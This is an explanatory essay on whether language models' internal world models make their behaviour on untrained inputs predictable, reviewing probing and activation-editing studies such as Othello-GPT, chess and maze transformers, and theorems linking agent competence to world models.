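# Whether richer internal world models make language models more predictable off-distribution

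## The question and the argument behind it

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. While learning this, some language models build an internal representation of the situation the text describes, such as the state of a game board or a position on a map, and of how that situation changes. Researchers call this representation a world model when the language model uses it to compute its outputs. World models are relevant to safety because developers can't test every input a language model will receive after release. If the model uses an orderly representation of its domain, an observer might be able to predict its behavior on untested inputs. It is an open question whether this is possible, and whether a richer world model, meaning one that covers more of the domain's state and rules, makes the behavior more predictable.

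OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind*, "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization." He doubts that one will arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. He adds that models now face environments less and less like those they were trained in, and that it can be hard to be sure how they will act there. If forecasts based on a model's internal picture of its situation worked, they would give developers a partial substitute for such a theory.

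### Training, and what falls outside it

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. The numbers computed along the way for a particular input are the model's activations. The weights are the strengths of the network's connections, which start out random, are adjusted throughout training and stay fixed afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights.

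In training, the network receives a stretch of text without its last token and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program then slightly adjusts the weights to give the token that came next a higher probability, and this repeats over an enormous body of text. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which a trained model should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely. Developers may later fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as conversations or answers that human raters preferred.

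No step of this procedure requires a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the usual reason to expect one anyway. Text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to predict text may also learn something about how the world described in the text works. Zhu says only that this may happen, which leaves open how much the network learns and how coherent that knowledge is.

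An input is off-distribution if the training data contained almost nothing like it. The input may have an unfamiliar value. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell describes a network that played the video game Breakout well but failed when researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. An input may also combine familiar things in a new way, such as a harmless mole next to a ruler. The same essay describes a classifier of skin photographs that treated a ruler as a sign of cancer, because the lesions photographed beside rulers in its training data were more often malignant.

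Greater length is easy to measure, and experimenters often use it. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports on networks trained on a form of addition up to length 16, alongside two related tasks up to length 32. Accuracy on addition rose quickly and held for lengths up to 16. For lengths 17 to 32, it varied considerably across five random sets of starting weights and fluctuated during training. It stayed low past 32. Finally, the task itself may be new, as when a network trained only on addition must subtract.

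It is hard to say what counts as off-distribution for the largest models because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), admits to not knowing how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything". Small networks are useful here because the experimenters made the training data themselves and know what they left out, but findings about a small network may not hold for a large one.

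### Accurate, systematic and predictable

An output is accurate if it is correct. Behaviour is systematic if it follows one compact rule across many inputs, even if the rule is wrong. It is erratic if it varies between similar inputs, or between repeated runs, in a way no compact rule describes. Behaviour is predictable if a stated observer, with stated information, can forecast it before anyone tries the input. People often use one of these words to mean another, and a toy case helps show how they differ.

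Suppose four machines learn to add only from sums in which both numbers and the total have at most three digits, so no example carries a 1 from the hundreds column into the thousands. All four answer every such sum correctly. Then someone types 2,745 + 1,638, which equals 4,383.

| Machine | Its answer to 2,745 + 1,638 | Accurate on four-digit sums? | Systematic? | What an observer must know to forecast it |
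|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct machine | 4,383 | Always | Yes | That it adds properly at any length |
| Carry-dropper | 3,383, because it never carries into the thousands | About half the time | Yes | Which carry it drops |
| Two-rule machine | 4,383 or 3,383, depending on its random starting weights | Depends on the copy | Yes, in each copy | Which rule this copy acquired |
| Patternless machine | Perhaps 4,383, perhaps 4,183 | Sometimes | No | No rule exists to know; past scores give only an average |

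The carry-dropper's answer is exactly 1,000 too low whenever the last three digits of the two numbers add up to 1,000 or more, which happens for just under half of random pairs. Anyone who knows the rule can still predict all of its answers, including the wrong ones, while an observer who knows only its perfect training record will expect it to make no mistakes.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes something close to this. It examines addition in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small language models that write a sum's digits from left to right and so must choose the first digit before writing the rest. The researchers proposed that the models look only one column ahead to decide whether to carry. That is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 is more than 9 and always produces a carry. For 147 + 255, the next column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a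 carry only if the units column does, so a model following this rule can do no better than chance in choosing between 3 and 4. The researchers then wrote 100 test sums for each of five carry patterns. Both models did poorly when the middle column added up to 9 and well otherwise.

The paper also derives an expected accuracy of 97.4 per cent for the first digit, close to Gemma's 97.12 per cent. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally common. In fact, ten of the hundred pairs of digits add up to 9, so on random digits the rule should be right about 95 per cent of the time, which is closer to Mistral's 94.6. The location of the errors is better evidence. Someone who knows the rule can tell which sums the model may get wrong, but not which answer it will give.

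The two-rule machine also has a real counterpart. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort sequences of 16 numbers. The networks sorted perfectly at that length. The researchers kept the order of the training data fixed, so only the random starting weights determined which of two procedures a network learned. They identified the procedure by disabling the second of the network's two attention layers, the parts that move information between tokens. Some networks still sorted perfectly, and the others failed almost completely. The networks that needed both layers could also sort longer sequences almost without error. Those that needed only one could not, and they failed even on short sequences if the numbers were consecutive,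 a case that random training data almost never contain.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) had already reported similar results for addition. Some training runs produced networks that added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but performance varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seeds. The training data and the scores at the training length are not enough to distinguish a copy that handles longer inputs from one that doesn't. Testing a single well-chosen input can distinguish them, as can an experiment on the network's internals. Neither method helps with the patternless machine. If it got 60 of the last 100 four-digit sums right, one may reasonably expect it to get about 60 of the next 100 right, but cannot predict which ones.

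Predictability, then, depends on the observer as well as the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this into a definition. In its simplest form, for one system and one user, unpredictability is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i), v ) ]

where i is the input, V is the validity of the outcome (whether it is correct, say, or safe), p̂ is a predictor's probability distribution for V, and S is a penalty that grows as the distribution departs from the validity v that actually results. E is the average over inputs, and the minimum runs over all the predictors within the observer's budget of data, memory and computing power. With no limit on the budget, every deterministic system has a Q of zero, since the observer could simply run a copy; that is why the budget has to be part of the definition. A system that always fails has a Q of zero as well. As *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature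 Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) puts it, "failing could be predictable".

The 2023 paper illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an expected validity of 62.5 per cent. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy the weather is. Two depend on both, and for the remaining two no simple function of road and fog gives a useful forecast. The average score doesn't show these differences. A passenger needs to know the validity envelope, the paper's term for the conditions under which one can forecast valid operation. The carry-dropper's envelope is sharply defined and contains all sums in which the addends' last three digits total less than 1,000.

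### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting predictability from world models runs as follows.

1. The model represents the state of its domain coherently: it treats inputs that lead to the same state alike, and inputs that lead to different states differently.
2. It computes its outputs from that representation.
3. Both of these things still hold off-distribution.
4. An observer can know beforehand the rule that leads from state to output.
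5. So an observer can forecast the model's behaviour off-distribution.

In an adding machine, the state is the two digits in the current column and the carry into it. A coherent machine must treat 2,745 + 1,638 and 2,795 + 1,588 alike in the thousands column, since both carry a 1 into it. All four machines could satisfy premises 1 and 2 on every three-digit sum. The carry-dropper and the patternless machine fail premise 3 because they lose or garble the carry at the fourth digit. The two-rule machine first fails at premise 4, at least for an observer who knows only the training data. Finding a tidy representation on familiar inputs would therefore not distinguish the four machines.

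If the premises are all true, the conclusion follows, provided that the observer can also work out which state an input leads to and has the means to apply the rule. The converse does not hold, so evidence that a model lacks a coherent world model is not by itself evidence that it is unpredictable. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity off a network's activations, on Mistral and Gemma as the models produced the first digit of a sum. The probes recovered the last digit less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing. The models seem to lack a full representation of the sum, but an observer can still predict where they will go wrong.

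Premise 4 is easy to overlook because in arithmetic the state determines the answer. In chess, even a perfect internal record of the board only narrows the next move to the legal ones, of which there may be thirty, and the choice among them depends on something else. A richer world model does not obviously help here. If it covers more of the domain, premise 1 could apply to a wider range of inputs, but the rule from state to output also has more to depend on.

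### Who expects what

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah take a similar view. It traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and react more safely. This camp thinks world models explain how language models can do so much that nobody explicitly trained them to do. The other camp thinks language models are large collections of disconnected rules of thumb, and expects them to be brittle where no rule applies. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), argues that language models have no stable, updatable model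 of anything, and calls their factual errors an "essentially unpredictable function" of small details of context. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) takes a milder position. It grants that current models are much less brittle than their predecessors but finds no strong evidence yet of abstract world models in them. The Yale Review essay a year later still describes their errors as bizarre and unpredictable.

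The critics' examples become outdated quickly. Marcus relied partly on illegal chess moves by o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, and by summer 2026 Mitchell was discussing an AI system that had solved a long-standing problem of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics in a new way. The camps are also less divided than their slogans suggest. Sutskever said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

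Critics and defenders disagree mostly about premise 1, and much less about the step from world model to dependable behaviour. Quanta Magazine gives robustness as the reason to want a world model, and Marcus blames the lack of one for unreliability. Even in premise 1, the link between rules of thumb and unpredictability is weaker than the critics' language suggests. The skin classifier's mistakes were easy to predict once somebody had noticed that it relied on rulers. A large language model may contain far more such rules than any observer could list, and some of them may conflict. In that case, the model is hard to predict because it has so many rules and the observer has limited resources.

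## What counts as an internal world model

Researchers use "world model" to mean several things. Zhu lists learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adds that one can even view a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as implicitly containing a model of its world. Whether a world model makes behaviour predictable depends on which of these one means, so it helps to start from a definition that an experiment could show a system fails to meet.

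### A definition for experimenters

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose such a definition, partly because they had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what was in dispute. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is the living room and everything in it. A camera turns the room into an image (step α), and a neural network turns the image into commands for the motors. If the network is split at one of its layers, f₁ is the computation before the split, Z is the activations at the split, and f₂ is the computation after it.

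An engineer could describe the room far more simply by marking the robot's position on a floor plan. Let φ be the step from the real room to the marked plan. The activations contain a world model if some function g reads the same plan off them:

g( f₁( α(w) ) ) = φ(w), for every state w of the world.

In words, photographing the room, running the first part of the network on the photo and reading its activations gives the same plan as looking at the room. Any network would pass this test if g and φ could be any functions, because we could pick any g and call its output the plan. So both must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Usually g is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and φ is something a person could work out.

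This still lets in some trivial cases, which Li and colleagues exclude with further conditions. The world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function can extract the plan from the input. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of parts of the world, including geography, so when a probe recovers the locations of cities from a language model's activations, more evidence is needed to show that the network learned the map. The world model must also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function can extract it from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of a text has to represent sentiment somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising.

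A network could meet all these conditions and never use its world model. The floor plan might sit in one half of the activations while f₂ computes the motor commands from the other half, and a probe would not reveal this. Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it. They cite a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative continuations when researchers held this neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The neuron influenced the sentiment of the text but did not determine the next character. Li and colleagues think causally complete world models may exist in networks trained on synthetic tasks, but doubt that anyone will ever find one in ChatGPT.

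Li and colleagues make two points that are important for off-distribution forecasts. First, a world model may be *local*, meaning that its defining equation holds only for some states of the world. They speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. An experimenter who has checked the equation only on familiar inputs does not know where it stops holding. Second, real networks almost never satisfy such equations exactly, so researchers accept a good approximation, and some have accepted anything well above chance. Li and colleagues point out that the network may then be combining a world model with assorted heuristics, as seems to happen in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. A forecast based on the world model would be wrong wherever the heuristics decide the output.

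By design, the definition leaves out how the state changes, which an observer also needs to know to forecast several steps ahead. For example, a floor plan shows where the robot is, but not where it would be after turning left.

### Correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers arrived at similar conditions by asking what makes a brain state represent something. Some of their theories start from structural correspondence, a mapping from internal items to external ones that preserves the relations among them. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places. But such correspondences are easy to find. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) argues that a correspondence can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses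 it.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies this idea to language models and divides exploitation into two parts. The first, causal sensitivity, requires the system to respond to the internal relations that match the world. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone could match their shades to objects in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The second, success relevance, requires the match to help explain how the system succeeds at its task. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, the match does not explain how the frog catches flies.

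Success relevance is hard to establish for a language model because the structure of text resembles the structure of the world. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may have an internal structure that corresponds to real countries and their capitals, or one that corresponds only to which names occur together in text. Both structures give the same answer for France, but they may give different answers for Australia, which writers probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams suggests adjusting the model's activations to fit first one structure and then the other, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. An observer who confuses the two structures will forecast the model's behavior well until it receives an input on which they differ.

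### Richness, coherence and use

A world model can be rich, coherent or used by the language model without having the other two properties. Suppose three versions of a language model each read a list of steps through a ten-room house, such as "two north, one east", and must say whether the square ahead is free.

- **Rich only.** The activations record a position and the walls and furniture of all ten rooms. However, "north, east" and "east, north" produce different recorded positions, although both lead to the same square. The model ignores the record and answers "free" whenever the last step was north.
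- **Coherent only.** The record covers just the kitchen, but there it is the same for every route to a given square and different for different squares. The model ignores this record too and follows the same rule about north.
- **Used only.** The record covers just the kitchen and depends on the route, and the model computes all its answers from it.

The rule about north predicts all of the first model's answers. The rich record does not affect them, so finding it with a probe could make someone wrongly confident about forecasting them. In the third model, an observer can predict the answer by reading the record during a run, but not from the list of steps and a plan of the house alone.

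If Li and colleagues' equation holds exactly for a set of inputs, the world model is coherent on those inputs, because any two that put the robot in the same place must give the same reading. If the equation holds only approximately, the size of the error is not enough to judge coherence. A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time may fail at random, or it may fail whenever the route contains a loop. To find out which, an experimenter has to compare different inputs that lead to the same state, as researchers have done with a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

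The first of the five steps in the argument for predictability requires the world model to be coherent, and the second requires the language model to use it. None of the five steps involves richness, and a record that covers more rooms can be wrong in more places.

### What a robust agent must have learned

One can try to prove from a network's behaviour that it must have a world model, without looking for one inside it. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is much weaker than its popular reading, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. A controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the theorem. Two papers from Google DeepMind prove something closer to the popular reading.

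In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. A causal model of the environment records which variables influence which others, and gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as is usually true of a diagnosis or a classification, and that no single decision is best under all circumstances. Someone then changes the environment by fixing or shifting the values of variables, or by picking at random among such changes, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the best achievable average score minus its own.

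The theorem concerns agents whose regret stays below a bound δ under every such change. For almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. The reconstruction may omit weak causal links.

Their own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment. A simplified version with numbers shows how the proof works. The doctor must say "ill" or "well", and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An outsider wants to learn what fraction p of treated patients are ill, but may only describe wards and ask for the doctor's answer. For a ward of treated patients the answer is "well", so p is below one half. For a ward in which every patient has been infected,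 it is "ill". The outsider then describes mixed wards, where each patient has had the treatment with probability q and the infection with probability 1 − q. The chance of illness is

qp + (1 − q),

and the doctor's answer switches where this equals one half, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2q). If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then p is 0.2. Asking the same questions about untreated patients reveals whether the treatment makes a difference. The full proof does this for one variable after another, working backwards from the utility along the chains of causes.

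A less careful doctor, with regret of up to 0.1, might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69. The outsider's estimate of p could then be from 11 to 27 per cent, a range that the error term accounts for.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Here a world model means an estimate of these probabilities, so it covers the changes that Li and colleagues leave out. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent must achieve every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.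 Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again relies on finding a switching point. The agent learns that it will return to state s and try action a there n times. It may pursue either of two goals: that the action leads to s′ at most r times, or more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" once r reaches the median number of times the action leads to s′. With ten trials and a switch at r = 7, the probability that the action leads to s′ must be about 0.7.

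For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a transition that happens half the time, the bound on the error is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101, so longer tasks require a more accurate model. But if a transition happens 1 per cent of the time, the bound at n = 101 is about 1.5 percentage points. This is larger than the probability itself, so even a very competent agent may have learned nothing about the transition. Many of the situations that worry safety engineers are similarly rare.

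Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. They must pick the best action for each immediate goal, but they can do so without estimating how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even partial information about these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

The method was also tested on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound guarantees nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved with goal length at about the rate the theorem gives.

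### The gap in the converse

In both theorems, competence implies a world model, whereas the argument for predictability requires inferring behaviour from a world model. Richens and Everitt do prove a result in that direction. Given a causal model with a small error, one can calculate a policy for any stated utility, and the policy's regret grows in proportion to the error. But this only shows what someone could calculate from the model, and a network that contains the model may calculate something else.

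The doctor may know that a fifth of treated patients are ill and still answer "ill" every time, because a missed case could lead to a lawsuit. To predict the answer from what the doctor knows, an observer also has to know what the doctor wants and that the doctor acts on that knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. They add that an agent could have a world model and still fail because it plans badly. Even a competent agent with a known goal is not fully predictable, since a doctor with regret of up to 0.1 may give either answer when the chance of illness is between 45 and 55 per cent.

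The theorems are also hard to use as evidence that a system is safe, because they assume that the agent does well under a wide range of changes, which is what a safety reviewer would be trying to establish. They are more useful for finding failures. If an agent's choices imply a badly wrong causal model, its regret must exceed the bound under at least one of the changes, and the faulty part of the model can help the reviewer decide which changes to test.

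Richens and colleagues suspect a similar circularity in experiments that edit a network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They think requiring a matching change amounts to assuming that the network already has a causal model. This objection seems too strong when the experimenter observes the change, since the edit could have failed to produce it.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

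The most doubtful assumption is that the observer knows the agent's objective. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone has written about it yet. A system whose task is to predict text should still answer "Warsaw", while one whose task is to tell the truth should answer "Kraków". Williams argues that pretraining on text gives a model the first task, while fine-tuning on human ratings can give it something like the second. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against treating any training objective as a complete description of what the trained system does. An observer who gets the objective wrong will also recover the wrong world model. If the doctor says "ill" whenever the chance of illness exceeds one third, the answer switches at q = 0.83, and an outsider who assumes a threshold of one half will conclude that 40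 per cent of treated patients are ill, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

The theorems' assumptions about the environment fit some uses better than others. Answering a medical question resembles the single-decision setting of the 2024 result, because the answer does not change the facts it is about. An agent that operates a computer does change its environment, and Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that their result extends to such cases. The 2025 theorem allows actions that change the environment, but it requires that the agent can always return to an earlier state, which it cannot do after sending an email. The theorem also requires that the agent sees the whole state, whereas a language model sees only text about it. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line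 of work and studies decisions under uncertainty.

Treating the text itself as the environment would avoid some of these problems, but a good language model is a model of that environment by definition, so this wouldn't show whether it also models the things the text describes. The theorems are most useful when a fine-tuned model pursues stated goals over many steps in a closed setting, such as a game or a simulated warehouse, because the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can compare them with the ones recovered from the model's choices.

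## Evidence from editing a model's internal state

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a world model is to find one in its activations, change it, and see whether the output changes to match. A probe can find a candidate, but the network may not use what the probe reads, as in the example of the ten-room house. The network may not even represent what the probe outputs. Suppose a probe gives the position of every piece in a board game, using the activations of a network that has only seen lists of moves. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful probe may be reading the list of moves from the activations and computing the board itself.

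Experimenters guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by trying the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. To find out whether the network uses the representation, they need a causal intervention, which has four steps:

1. Find the direction in the activations that encodes a fact, such as a white disc on square E6. A direction here is a list of numbers that one can add to the activations.
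2. Give the network an ordinary input and, partway through the run, shift the activations until they encode a different fact, such as a black disc on E6.
3. Work out from the rules of the domain which outputs would fit the changed state.
4. Compare these with the network's actual outputs.

The input is the same with and without the edit, so any difference in the output must come from the edited activations.

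### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs change colour. One move can change discs several squares away, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, with no information about the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began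 with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Slightly more complex nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network.

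For the edits, the researchers changed the colour of one disc in each of 1,000 partial games. A nonlinear probe gives no single direction to add, so they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the disc's original colour.

For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 per cent of the boards had no errors.

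A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. After Black's first move, for example, there are always four black discs and one white, so changing the colour of any of them gives an impossible board. On such boards the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are off-distribution because no game in the training data could have led to them. The network still applied the rules of Othello to them, so anyone who knew those rules could have predicted its output.

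### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. The direction for "mine" therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe cannot use one direction to detect "black" on every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6 per cent of squares.

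The edit then became a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the activations, p is the direction for, say, "mine" on E6, and α sets the strength. It worked as well as the more elaborate method.

| Study | Edit to Othello-GPT | Errors per board without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's colour, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Change a disc's colour, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
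| Nanda and colleagues | Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | The same, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Remove the record that a disc has just flipped | 1.69 | 0.49 |

In the second half of the game, the network seems to have a second way of finding legal moves, because it often computes them correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler rules once few squares are empty. Edits to the network's internal board after move 30 still worked, so that board also affects the output in this phase, though other things may too.

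Later work supports the finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines how much of the board can be filled in without working out any flips, since a probe could score well on that part alone. It concludes that the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probe reads discs as "mine" and "yours". In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear. Directions found with one game's probe edited the other game's board almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, though they compared and read the models' representations rather than editing them.

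### Chess and mazes

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and the same methods had worked poorly on a version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the version had been trained on too few human games. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, and linear probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger one. In each of 5,000 positions, he then found the piece the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from its internal state, and sampled five moves. Only 40.5 per cent of the unedited network's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92 per cent.

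The chess networks also represent the players' skill, which affects their play on unfamiliar boards. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent. A probe for player skill classed 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill. Adding the direction for high skill to the network's activations raised the win rate to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the network had been predicting the moves of weak players, because only weak players would reach such positions. Someone who knew only how the network represented the board would not have expected the drop.

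In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the path through a maze, given a list of open connections between neighbouring cells, a start and a target. Earlier researchers had failed to edit such networks with linear probes. Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and found features that marked individual connections. Turning on one of these features should make the transformer act as if that connection were open.

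The edits often worked, and adding connections worked better than removing them. One network, nicknamed Stan, used a feature for the specific connection together with a general one, which may be why edits along single probe directions had failed. In Stan, additions worked in 35 per cent of cases and removals never did. The removals failed because the input text included an extra connection, and Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than it saw in training, so it failed before the edit could help. Yet Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers added it to the activations instead of the text.

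Networks can also solve similar tasks without a stored map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes networks that learned to navigate from sequences of directions. The researchers erased the activations for all past directions at successive layers. By layer 8, one network no longer needed them, so it had apparently combined them into a record of its position. The paper found that other networks kept recomputing their position from the path.

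### Which premises the edits support

For the inputs tested, these experiments support the first two premises of the argument for predictability. The direction for a square works across games that reached their positions by different moves, so the representation is largely coherent. The output changes to match the edits, so the network uses the representation. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) similarly concludes that the edits show a board representation with a role in prediction, but adds that calling it a world model does not establish any further kind of understanding.

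The coherence is not perfect. A probe with 99.6 per cent accuracy on each square would still get at least one square wrong on about 23 per cent of boards if its errors were independent across the 64 squares. The errors are actually more common late in the game, and it is unclear whether the network fails to track the board there or has less need to. The edits also provide little evidence about how the network computes the board, which it might do with many local rules.

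The third premise, that all this still holds off-distribution, has two parts. The network must build the right state from an unfamiliar input, and it must then compute its output from that state in the usual way. Edits test only the second part, because they start from an ordinary input and put the unusual state in by hand. Othello-GPT passed this test on impossible boards. Stan sometimes passed it too, but could not build the state from a longer text, so the successful edits alone would have given too optimistic a picture of how it handles long mazes. The best evidence from Othello on the first part is the copy trained without one of the opening moves, but its games were otherwise quite ordinary.

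### Full-size language models

Results from general-purpose language models are more mixed. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 3 billion weights sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They found directions in the model's internal state for six spatial relations, asked where the object was, and added one of the directions just before the model answered. The model named the added relation in 446 of 600 cases, including every case for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 of 100 for "behind". However, an edit could pass this test just by making the word "above" more likely. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also gave the right answer to a question that didn't use the word, such as which object is lower.

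Williams describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved a model's activations closer to, or further from, the real coordinates of a city such as Tokyo. Moving them closer did not improve the model's performance much, perhaps because it was already near its best. The experiment did not compare real geography with the structure of text about places, so it doesn't show which one the model relies on.

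*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studies agents that must track changing facts, such as whether something is locked. The experimenters paired runs of Qwen3-8B that differed in such a fact and copied activations from one run into the other (activation patching). At the final token, copying only the component along one direction had about the same effect as copying the full activation, and random directions had no effect. The paper cautions that this direction is enough to shift the answer, but the model may also rely on something else. This experiment, too, asked the model to report the state, which is easier to check than whether the model would act on it.

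An edit meant to change an agent's actions worked much less well. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could easily read how settled an agent's choice was from the last few tokens of its reasoning. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Copying the whole state for up to 12 tokens raised this to 20.8 per cent. Changes to the written reasoning had strong effects, so the text may have determined the action more than the edited activations did. These low rates are weaker evidence against editing than they appear, because the probe read how decided the agent was, while the edit tried to change what it had decided.

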